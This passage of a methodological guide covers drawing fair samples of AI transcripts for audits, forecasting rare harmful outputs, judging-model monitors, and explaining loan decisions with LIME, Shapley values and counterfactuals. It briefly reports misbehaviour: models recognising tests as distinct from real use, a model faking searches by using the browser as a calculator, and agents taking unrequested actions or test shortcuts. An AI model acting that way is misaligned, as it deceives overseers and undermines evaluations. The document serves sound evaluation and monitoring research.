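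Developers can draw far larger samples than they print. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI drew user messages uniformly at random from ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply to each, and used other models to look for misbehaviour in the replies. For one release, they also checked about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They calculated that this sample would very probably contain at least ten instances of any new kind that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. The calculation assumes that the audit notices every kind that appears ten times. They also say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it is about 10%.

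Popular models answer so many requests that even failures this rare will occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict them from small samples. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that got a safe answer once may still have, say, a 0.5% chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers estimated this chance, *p*, for each request in a test set and converted it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of requests.

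When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are useful for deciding whether a model needs more protection, but they are loose estimates. They also depend on which requests happen to be in the test set, because only the top ten determine the forecast line.

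### Draws from each group

A random sample may contain too few members of a small group to support reliable conclusions about them. Suppose 90% of the bank's applicants are salaried and 10% are self-employed, and an auditor wants to know how many refusal letters give an inaccurate reason. A random draw of 200 letters would include only about 20 to self-employed people. If she draws 100 from each group instead, she can compare the groups more reliably. This is called a stratified draw, and the groups are called strata.

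Say she finds two bad letters among the 100 salaried applicants and ten among the 100 self-employed. The raw error rate of 6% (12 out of 200) is too high because she deliberately oversampled the self-employed. To correct it, she multiplies each group's rate by its share of all refused applicants and adds the results. If the shares among refusals are also 90% and 10%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. A report should give the two separate rates as well, because the overall rate doesn't show that errors are five times as common among the self-employed.

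The same method works for types of use. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, who include staff of the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies, advise reviewers to sample important but uncommon categories, such as conversations about mental health crises, at a higher rate. These conversations might be only 5% of a chatbot's traffic.

Some samples can't be reweighted. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, needed messages that a model could answer only by remembering something from much earlier. A sample drawn in proportion to ordinary traffic contained only 40 such messages, so the researchers added 364 more chosen for this property. The extra messages allow more precise comparisons between models, but because all of them need memory, they can't be used to estimate how often users send such messages.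 The paper therefore calculates rates for ordinary traffic only from the proportional sample, and states which sample each figure comes from.

### Typical cases, main reasons and borderline decisions

An author with room for only six examples may prefer a varied set to a random one. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposed showing both prototypes, which are typical cases, and "criticisms", which are cases the prototypes represent badly. For the bank, a prototype might be a salaried applicant with a car loan, and a criticism might be a retired farmer with large savings and no salary. People tend to over-generalise from typical examples, which the criticisms are meant to prevent.

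The program first adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the case that brings the set closest to the whole dataset. It then calculates each remaining case's average similarity to the dataset minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large difference means that the prototypes represent that part of the data badly, so the program chooses its criticisms from these cases, favouring ones that are unlike each other.

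Kim and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to assign new images to one of two groups. They saw either all the images in each group, prototypes alone, prototypes with criticisms, or a few random images. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, wrote that people performed best with prototypes and criticisms together. Only three people took part, answering 21 questions each, so this is weak evidence. The method also selects cases by what the data look like, regardless of what a model does with them. A set of typical and untypical applicants could easily omit the ones the bank's model gets wrong.

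*Submodular pick* instead selects cases using explanations of the model's decisions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it along with LIME, a method for explaining single decisions. The aim was to let people judge a whole model by reading a few explained decisions, because accuracy figures can hide serious faults. In one medical dataset, for example, patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model that used them would score well in tests and fail in a new hospital, but a reader who saw "patient ID" listed as a reason for a decision would notice the problem at once.

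Submodular pick first explains every case in the dataset and adds up how much each input mattered across all of them. It then chooses cases that together cover as much of this total importance as possible. Suppose the importance in the bank's model divides into 50 points for debts, 30 for income, 15 for late payments and 5 for birthplace, and three applications are available:

- Application A, which the model scored on debts and income, covers 80 points.
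- Application B, which it scored on debts and late payments, covers 65.
- Application C, which it scored on late payments and birthplace, covers 20.

The program picks A first. Because A already covers debts, B would now add only 15 new points, while C would add 20. So the program picks C second, even though B covers more on its own. "Submodular" refers to these diminishing returns.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes a test in which people used explained examples to decide which of two models was better. With randomly chosen examples, 75% of them picked the right one, and with submodular pick the share was higher. The survey notes as a drawback that the method must explain every case in order to show a few. The selection also depends on the quality of the explanations, and it can miss an input that matters greatly to only a few people, because the input's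 total importance across all cases is low. If the report had room for one application, readers would not learn that the model uses birthplace.

Borderline cases show which small differences change a decision. The bank's threshold is 0.7, so a report might print one application that scored 0.69 beside a similar one that scored 0.71. An auditor could see which difference changed the decision and ask whether it should matter. Agents in use have no such threshold, but tests of agents often do, and Dubois and colleagues recommend reading runs that barely passed or barely failed. They also suggest reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut that the test's designers didn't intend. None of these cases are typical, and a report that printed only borderline refusals would make the bank's decisions look more arbitrary than they are.

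### Known failures, worst cases and illustrations

Developers keep collections of inputs that caused trouble before and run them on each new model. This is a sensible way to check whether an old fault has gone, but it gives a bad estimate of how often the fault occurs. Williams and colleagues compared one such collection of real prompts at OpenAI with ordinary ChatGPT traffic. On the collected prompts, GPT-5 produced unacceptable hateful content 11.7% of the time. In ordinary use the rate was 11.4 per 100,000 replies, about a thousand times lower.

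The collection of difficult prompts also predicted changes poorly. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on the difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use they fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Across 13 cases where a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly seven times and the random draws 12 times. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was at least as accurate on average as using the random draws.

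Auditors can also search for new failures, for instance by rewording an instruction until the agent cancels a payment. A successful search proves that the failure is possible but doesn't measure how often users will encounter it, because the number of attempts depends on the searcher's skill and patience. Ten failures in 50 attempts would not mean that users see a failure in 20% of runs, since users aren't trying to cause one.

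The one exception is when the searcher knows how much more likely the search was than ordinary use to produce each input or output, because she can then correct for the difference. If the search made an output 50 times as likely, each such output counts as a fiftieth of a case. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) gives the general weight as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is the probability of a case in the original data and *q* is its probability under the selection rule. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used this technique to estimate how often a model would answer particular requests harmfully. For most requests, 1,000 samples drawn this way gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples. An auditor who just keeps rewording a prompt can't make this correction because she doesn't know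 the probabilities.

Hand-picked examples are not selected by any rule. They are often the clearest way to show what a behaviour looks like, and Dubois and colleagues accept them for communication but not for drawing conclusions. As long as the report also gives the percentage, a manager learns more about the problem from one cancelled payment and its transcript than from the percentage.

### When the strongest examples mislead

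To find out what a neuron (a single unit in the network) responds to, researchers often feed the model many sentences and read the ones that activate the neuron most strongly. If these sentences have something in common, the neuron may be detecting it, but these examples alone don't establish that.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that examples drawn from a single dataset can mislead. They looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were mostly about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these datasets would have suggested a clear meaning,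 but the three meanings are unrelated.

To see how common this was, the researchers used four datasets totaling 624,712 sentences. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. A pattern among the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that a particular neuron has a meaning of its own. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

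Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of language, and BERT's activations for the four datasets fall into separate clusters. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top ten sentences are often close neighbours that would resemble each other anyway. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 24 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40.

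The paper leaves open the possibility that some neurons have stable meanings. It also reports a test of whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any single dataset, this happened for about a quarter of word-neuron pairs. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is far more than chance would produce. The paper's main advice is to test every interpretation on several datasets.

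Some later work has followed it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and checked that the top examples for each unit came from at least two of those datasets. It also studied only neurons tied to predicting a particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds most strongly in one kind of text. Requiring two datasets is a fairly weak check, given that neuron 221 seemed to mean something different in each of three. A report that illustrates a unit with its top examples should at least name the datasets, and would be more convincing if it also showed sentences that activate the unit moderately.

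### Test inputs, real use and privacy

Random samples from a test represent real use only if the test resembles it, and models can often tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. When a model recognises tests this often, even 299 clean samples from a test could be misleading about real use.

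Real prompts remove most of these clues, but the test environment has to be realistic too. In one new misbehaviour, OpenAI's models used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between their simulation and the live system. Realistic testing is harder for agents, since nobody can safely let an untested agent cancel real payments. For coding agents, the researchers had a language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had no extra information, another model mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. When it had the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, among other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to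 the 50% expected from guessing.

Privacy restricts what a developer may sample and print. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and only after software had removed identifying details. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's enterprise and programming services. A company would probably run its invoice agent through one of those services, so it could learn little about its own agent from these samples. The paper publishes overall rates but no real conversations.

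Redaction allows a report to include more examples, but it can remove details needed to understand them. An auditor who wants to know why the agent treated an invoice as a duplicate needs the invoice numbers and the supplier's name. Removing the refused applicant's birthplace protects her, but it also hides whether it contributed to the refusal. It would usually be better to leave such details out of the published version and show them to an auditor in confidence than to delete them.

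Outsiders can use public conversations instead, such as those in WildChat, which were collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each model. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. They are accurate enough for an outside researcher to catch a large discrepancy in a developer's claims about a chatbot. Williams and colleagues did not test whether public data would work as well for agents.

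### Selection by a judging model

People cannot read millions of transcripts, so developers use language models to pick out the suspicious ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's own reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people review at most about 0.0001% of the agents' transcripts. If a report takes its examples from those 50, the monitors' criteria for suspicious behaviour largely determine which examples readers see.

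A judging model can miss real cases and raise false alarms. Suppose one checks 10,000 of the invoice agent's runs, of which 100 contain an unrequested action. It catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 99 harmless runs. Someone who reads all 179 flagged runs will discover the false alarms but none of the 20 misses, and may report a rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 1%. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to sample the unflagged runs as well. The sample may need to be large, because only 20 of the 9,821 unflagged runs are misses, and a random sample of 300 would have only about a 46% chance of including at least one.

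The same guide lists other faults in judging models. They sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, so they should cite the passage they rely on. Some start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it. They can also favour outputs from themselves or similar models, so a developer has reason not to rely on its own model alone. Keyword searches avoid that bias but miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", and found that models also refused in many other ways.

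### What a report should disclose

Readers can interpret a set of examples only if they know the pool it came from, the exclusions, the selection rule, the number drawn and who did the drawing. For the invoice agent, an adequate statement could be quite short:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Pool | 20,000 runs of version 2.3 at 14 companies, March to May |
| Exclusions | 2,400 runs at two companies that refused consent; 600 runs that crashed |
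| Rule | Random draw within each of three types of task, fixed before anyone read a run |
| Number | 100 runs of each type; the report prints 12 of the 300, also chosen at random |
| Who drew them | An outside auditor, from the developer's full list of run numbers |

Some recent papers already describe much of their selection process. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports randomly sampling 20 transcripts of a coding agent from roughly 3,000 donated by four research fellows. Before sampling, it excluded transcripts with five turns or fewer, those of subordinate agents, and those longer than 70,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Readers can therefore tell that the 20 transcripts reflect the habits of four people and omit the longest sessions, where an agent has the most opportunity to go wrong.

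Exclusions can change what a sample represents. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) drew 100 coding sessions from a pool of 716 to use as realistic starting points for its tests. It rotated through code projects, because a purely random draw would have taken about 30 sessions from a single project. It also dropped sessions that earlier researchers had labelled as misaligned. Both choices suit the paper's purpose, but anyone who used the 100 sessions to estimate how often coding agents misbehave would get a figure that is far too low. Readers can avoid this mistake only because the paper describes its exclusions.

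It matters who draws the sample because a developer can draw more than once. If the agent took unrequested actions in 20% of its runs, a random set of five would contain no such runs about 33% of the time. A developer who kept drawing sets of five until one had none would need about three attempts on average, and could truthfully say that the computer had chosen the published runs at random. An auditor who draws the sample herself prevents this, as long as the list she draws from is complete.

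## How a single decision is explained

An auditor who has drawn a fair sample of the bank's refusals still has to find out why the model refused each applicant. Three methods are widely used for this with predictive models. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the bank's model for inputs close to one applicant's, Shapley values divide her score among her characteristics, and a counterfactual explanation finds a change that would have reversed the decision. All three change the inputs and observe the output, so the bank can use them even if nobody can interpret the model's internal workings. However, they can give different reasons for the same refusal.

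### A loan model with four scores

The differences are easy to see in a very small model. Suppose the bank scores applicants only on whether they own their home and whether their card debt is high. A higher score is better here, unlike with the risk score of 0.794, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 45.

| | Low card debt | High card debt |
|---|---|---|
| Renter | 50 | 40 |
| Homeowner | 60 | 30 |

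The refused applicant is a homeowner with high debt, so she scores 30. Owning a home adds 10 points for people with low debt but takes 10 away from people with high debt, perhaps because homeowners with card debts also have mortgages to pay. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another, as the effect of owning a home depends on debt here.

The explanation would be simple if the inputs didn't interact. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the American bank Wells Fargo, starts with a model that just adds up points. Each input's contribution is then the points the applicant got for it minus the points a comparison case got. The model above has no single number of points for owning a home, so each method needs its own way to choose one.

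### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record by changing some of her characteristics at random.
2. Run the bank's model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the real record. The paper uses exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance and *σ*, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls.
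4. Pick a few inputs, up to a fixed number, and fit a simple additive model to the results, making the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible.

The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. The loan model has only four possible records, so LIME can use all of them. In this example, the applicant's record has a weight of 1, the two records that differ from hers in one fact have a weight of ½ each, and the record that differs in both has a weight of ¼. The best-fitting simple model starts at about 59 for a renter with low debt, subtracts 3.3 for owning a home and subtracts 23.3 for high debt. It gives the applicant about 32, slightly more than her real score of 30.

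These numbers depend on the kernel width. If the width is so large that all four records count equally, owning a home gets 0 and high debt gets −20. As the width shrinks towards zero, the two numbers approach −10 and −30. Debt is the main reason each time, but a reader could conclude either that owning a home made no difference or that it lost the applicant 10 points.

The problem can be worse with inputs that vary continuously. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) fitted lines to a wavy score curve over ranges of different widths around the same point. Some lines sloped upwards and others downwards, so the explanations gave opposite advice. They compare this to a driver asking which way is north, where the best answer depends on how far she is going, because a road that starts northwards may soon turn back.

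Chance also affects the explanation, because a model with dozens of inputs has too many possible records to try them all, so LIME uses a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a decision by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 random copies of the record. They describe LIME as fairly robust to this sampling, because copies that differ greatly from the original record get little weight. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting LIME involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

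LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program would probably have failed on text from other sources.

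Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest measuring how well the simple model matches the original on the altered copies, and showing the result to the user. In the loan example, with the ½ and ¼ weights, the simple model is off by about 2 points for the applicant but by about 9 for a renter with low debt. Nair and colleagues object to using LIME for refusal letters because of this kind of error. If the refused applicant is very different from the people the bank approves, a line fitted close to her may not describe what separates her from them.

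### Shapley values: dividing the difference in scores

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a decision, the method treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a reference case.

Take a renter with low debt, who scores 50, as the reference. The applicant scores 30, so the method has to account for −20 points. It starts with the reference and changes one fact at a time until the record matches the applicant's:

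- Changing to homeowner first raises the score from 50 to 60 (+10). Changing to high debt then lowers it from 60 to 30 (−30).
- Changing to high debt first lowers the score from 50 to 40 (−10). Changing to homeowner then lowers it from 40 to 30 (−10).

Each input's Shapley value is the average of its changes over both orders. Homeownership gets (10 − 10)/2 = 0, and debt gets (−30 − 10)/2 = −20.

For any number of inputs *n*, the value of input *i* is

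φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* change before *i*. With three inputs, the fraction is ⅓ when *i* changes first, ⅓ when it changes last, and ⅙ for each of the two cases in which it changes second.

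The calculation needs 2^*n* scores for *n* inputs, or 1,024 for ten inputs and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider this practical for up to about twenty inputs. Beyond that, analysts usually either estimate the values from a sample of sets or group inputs together.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for using this average. They proposed a version called SHAP and showed that Shapley values are the only way to divide a score additively that satisfies three conditions:

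- Local accuracy: the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the starting score.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case being explained gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input's effect increases or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, the input's contribution must not fall.

These conditions make the division fair among inputs. They have nothing to do with whether the bank treats its applicants fairly.

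LIME usually breaks at least one of these conditions. In the loan example it broke local accuracy, since its simple model gave 32 instead of 30. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's fit produce Shapley values. These weights are infinite for the applicant's record and for the reference, which forces the simple model to match both exactly. With them, the loan example again gives 0 for homeownership and −20 for debt.

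### The reference case can change the main reason

The theorem shows how to divide the difference once someone has chosen a reference. It does not show which reference to choose. For the same applicant and the same model, the results are:

| Reference | Its score | Homeownership | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter, low debt | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| Renter, high debt | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Homeowner, low debt | 60 | 0 | −30 |
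| Average of all applicants | 49 | −2 | −17 |

Compared with a renter who also has high debt, the applicant's only disadvantage is that she owns her home. Both have the same debt, so it cannot explain any of the difference. Each row is correct for a different comparison.

The last row assumes that 40% of applicants are renters with low debt, 30% homeowners with low debt, 20% renters with high debt and 10% homeowners with high debt. SHAP uses an average as its starting point, which is a natural choice, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no possible case with the average score. In this example the average is 49, and no applicant can get that score.

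When the reference is an average, the bank must also choose how to fill in the facts it has not yet changed to the applicant's. Drawing them from all applicants gives −2 and −17, as in the table, while drawing them only from applicants who share the facts already changed gives about −1.6 and −17.4. The difference is small here but can be larger when inputs are closely related. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends drawing from all applicants to explain the model itself. It favors drawing only from those who share the changed facts to explain the wider system the model belongs to, where impossible combinations of facts could cause problems.

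*The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that whoever wants the explanation should choose the reference to suit their question. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me when you approved others?" needs a comparison with people the bank approved. In the loan model, debt is the only reason for the refusal when the reference is either kind of approved applicant. Homeownership becomes the main reason only when the reference is a renter with high debt, whom the bank would also refuse.

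Even when an applicant is compared only with people who passed, the main reason given for her score can depend on which of those people are chosen. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, October 2026) describes a simulated applicant with a recent serious late payment who was using 53% of her available credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, her late payments were the main reason for her low score. When she was compared with people who had passed with payment records more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, her use of credit became the main reason, although neither she nor the model had changed.

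Regulation B's commentary permits more than one comparison group, so an American lender could choose whichever gives the least embarrassing reason. This would be harder if the lender had to fix the group before seeing any results and describe it in the report.

### A zero does not mean no influence

When the baseline is a renter with low debt, homeownership gets a Shapley value of 0 even though the model uses it. The value is 0 because it averages a 10-point gain and a 10-point loss.

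Suppose the bank lowered its threshold to 35. The applicant would still fail with 30 points, but a renter with the same debt would pass with 40. The applicant's homeownership would then decide the outcome, but its Shapley value would still be 0. An auditor checking whether the model penalises a foreign birthplace therefore can't rely on a Shapley value of 0. She should change only the birthplace for many applicants and see whether their scores move.

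Zeros can also appear when two inputs contain the same information. Sudjianto and Burakov study a different measure, how much an input adds to a prediction of default once the rest of the record is known. If two inputs record the same late payment, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both get zero, even though the late payment may be the most informative fact in the file.

### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that reverses the decision

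Wachter and colleagues proposed telling people which values in their record led to their score and which different values (a counterfactual) would have led to another. The best counterfactual changes the record as little as possible.

The refused applicant's details could differ in three ways. If she had low debt, she would score 60 and pass. If she were a renter, she would score 40 and still fail. If both were different, she would score 50 and pass, but this changes more than necessary. The counterfactual explanation is therefore "if your card debt had been low, we would have approved the loan".

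Models with more inputs require a search. A computer looks for a record *x′* that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

*λ* (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's real record, *f* is the model, *y′* is the score she needs and *d* measures the distance between the two records. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. The search raises *λ* until the new score is close enough to the target. It is repeated from several random starting records because a single run can get stuck on a poor answer. The different answers can serve as alternative explanations.

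The distance measure determines which change counts as smallest. Suppose the full model also uses monthly income, and the applicant would pass with either 4,000 pounds less debt or 300 pounds more income a month. In pounds, the increase in income is smaller. Wachter and colleagues instead divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of people's values from the middle value. If this deviation is 4,000 pounds for debt and 200 pounds for monthly income, the distances are 1 and 1.5, so lowering the debt is the smaller change.

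Their experiments show that a poor choice of distance can produce absurd explanations. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes to each student's data that would give an average prediction. With a simple squared distance, the search gave values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data coded only as 0 or 1. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the search produced earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the scaled distance, these absurd grades disappeared and the search changed fewer inputs. The explanation for one student was that she would have had an average prediction if her exam score had been 33.5 and she had been white.

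That explanation was useless as advice, but it showed that the network's prediction for her depended on race. The explanations for white students never mentioned race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this doesn't show race was irrelevant to the predictions for them. Similarly, the counterfactual in the loan example leaves out homeownership even though the model uses it.

A counterfactual meant as advice needs further limits. The search should use only values that occur in reality and not change fixed facts such as age or birthplace. It should also change related facts together, since a higher income may require a different job. Wachter and colleagues' basic method treats inputs as independent, which they defend as good enough for helping people find errors in their records. Nair and colleagues suggest searching only among the characteristics an applicant can change.

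Even then, the change that the computer calculates as smallest may not be the easiest for the applicant. Rudin points out that one person may find it easier to save 5,000 dollars, and another to find a job that pays 500 dollars more a week. The bank rarely knows which is easier for a particular applicant, and she may find a pay rise harder to get than she expected. Offering several counterfactuals helps, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. The bank should also say that these describe the model that made the decision, because the bank may have replaced that model by the time she has paid off her debt.

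### From scores to a letter

Lenders usually have to send a refused applicant a few short reasons. To derive these from Shapley values, the lender chooses a reference to compare the applicant with and calculates each input's contribution. It then combines inputs that measure nearly the same thing, drops those that helped the applicant, ranks the rest and puts the top few into words.

Nair and colleagues carried out most of these steps on simulated credit card data with ten inputs. Their model refused anyone with a predicted chance of default above 25%. The reference had the 75th-percentile value for every input, after some rescaling, and a 1.6% chance of default. One refused applicant had a 29.4% chance. Her short credit history accounted for 59.5% of the difference from the reference (measured in log-odds, a scale on which contributions add up more naturally). Credit inquiries by lenders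 in the past year accounted for 31.2%, which rose to 36.2% when the researchers added the other input that measured inquiries. Her letter would give her short credit history and too many recent inquiries as the reasons.

Combining inputs mattered more for another applicant, who had an 85.8% chance of default. Three of her four largest contributions were different measures of overdue payments, so a letter with four reasons would have given almost the same reason three times. Combined, overdue payments accounted for 75.7% and credit history for 30.2%. (The total is above 100% because other inputs counted slightly in her favour.)

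A combined score can leave the bank unsure which reason to give an applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov group card balance, credit limit and the share of credit used, because any two of them determine the third. If the group counts against an applicant, the bank cannot tell from the score alone whether to mention a high balance or a low limit. She could lower her balance by repaying debt, but her limit is mostly up to her lenders.

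For the homeowner with high debt, the letter might read "level of card debt too high". This is accurate, but it omits most of what the bank knows:

- The comparison. The reason depends on the reference case, which the letter does not mention.
- The size. Applicants who scored 44 and 10 could get the same letter, though one almost passed.
- The interaction. The applicant cannot tell that owning a home would help her if her debt were low.

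The bank could explain much of this in one more sentence: "With low card debt and no other change, you would have scored 60, and we approve applications that score 45 or more." It would also need to give the actual limit for low debt. One counterfactual per applicant reveals much less of the model than the full table does, though some lenders would worry that it reveals too much.

### Rudin's case for readable models

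Rudin advises building readable models when much is at stake, which would remove the need for a separate explanation. She doubts that post-hoc explanations are accurate, and she also gives practical reasons for her advice. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take it into account themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. Data entry is another problem. If clerks get 1% of the model's 130 or more factors wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake. When something goes wrong with an explained black box, its owner also has to check both the original model and the one that explains it.

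A readable model's decision can have a short explanation even if the whole model is long. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of a list of conditions, such as having both a recent late payment and a high share of overdue accounts. The list might have hundreds of entries, but the lender can show an applicant just the one she met. This explanation is faithful because it is the rule the model applied. An applicant who met two conditions would need to know about both, since correcting one would not get her approved.

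The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition, but she expects no such gain for records like the bank's. Her evidence includes a 2018 competition in which FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. She reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes, and that a readable model won one of the prizes. She helped create that model, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive.

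In another of her projects, which predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions considerably. A comparison of algorithms on a fixed dataset would not show this benefit.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate models that are also readable. When data is limited, many different models often perform almost equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. She presents this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular dataset.

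The hypothesis creates a problem for every kind of explanation, because several equally accurate models may refuse the same applicant for different reasons. Her letter then describes the model the bank happened to choose, and she may learn little from it about why people like her fail to repay. Rudin considers the variety an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but she acknowledges that some researchers disagree.

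Later evidence from Nair and colleagues partly supports her. They trained one ordinary neural network and another that had to follow common-sense rules, such as that more overdue accounts must never lower the predicted risk. They compared the two by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. On new data, the constrained network scored 0.797 and the ordinary one 0.787. The rules did not visibly reduce accuracy, though the data were simulated and a gap this small may be chance. Nobody could follow the constrained network's calculations either, so the result supports adding sensible rules to a model more than replacing it with a scorecard.

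Another objection is that readable models are harder to build. Rudin accepts that they often take more computation and expertise, and that many organisations lack the staff, but she replies that the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes decision far outweighs the analyst's time. Wachter and colleagues worry that legally requiring understandable logic could rule out many standard methods. They prefer counterfactuals because these are easy to compute and protect trade secrets. Rudin regards that protection as part of the problem, because a company can profit from selling a secret model without being responsible for the quality of its individual predictions.

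Explaining a readable model's decision still requires choosing a reference. The loan model with four scores is completely readable, yet the main reason for its decision changed with the comparison. But with a readable model, the bank can publish the whole table, and the applicant can make any comparison she likes.

### Records that allow someone to repeat an explanation

An applicant may challenge her letter months later, after the bank has retrained its model. Wachter and colleagues say a counterfactual must come from the model as it was at the time of the decision. The bank therefore has to compute the explanation immediately or keep a copy of that model.

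Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, treat such records as a requirement that an auditor can check. Provenance means the recorded history of data and models. For counterfactual explanations, they propose saving the training and test data, the steps that prepared the data, the chosen inputs and the explanations themselves. They tested the idea on a simple regression model and recovered the same formula as the original code by following the saved steps in a spreadsheet. They also found that several popular tracking tools weren't built to record details such as how developers prepared the data or selected inputs.

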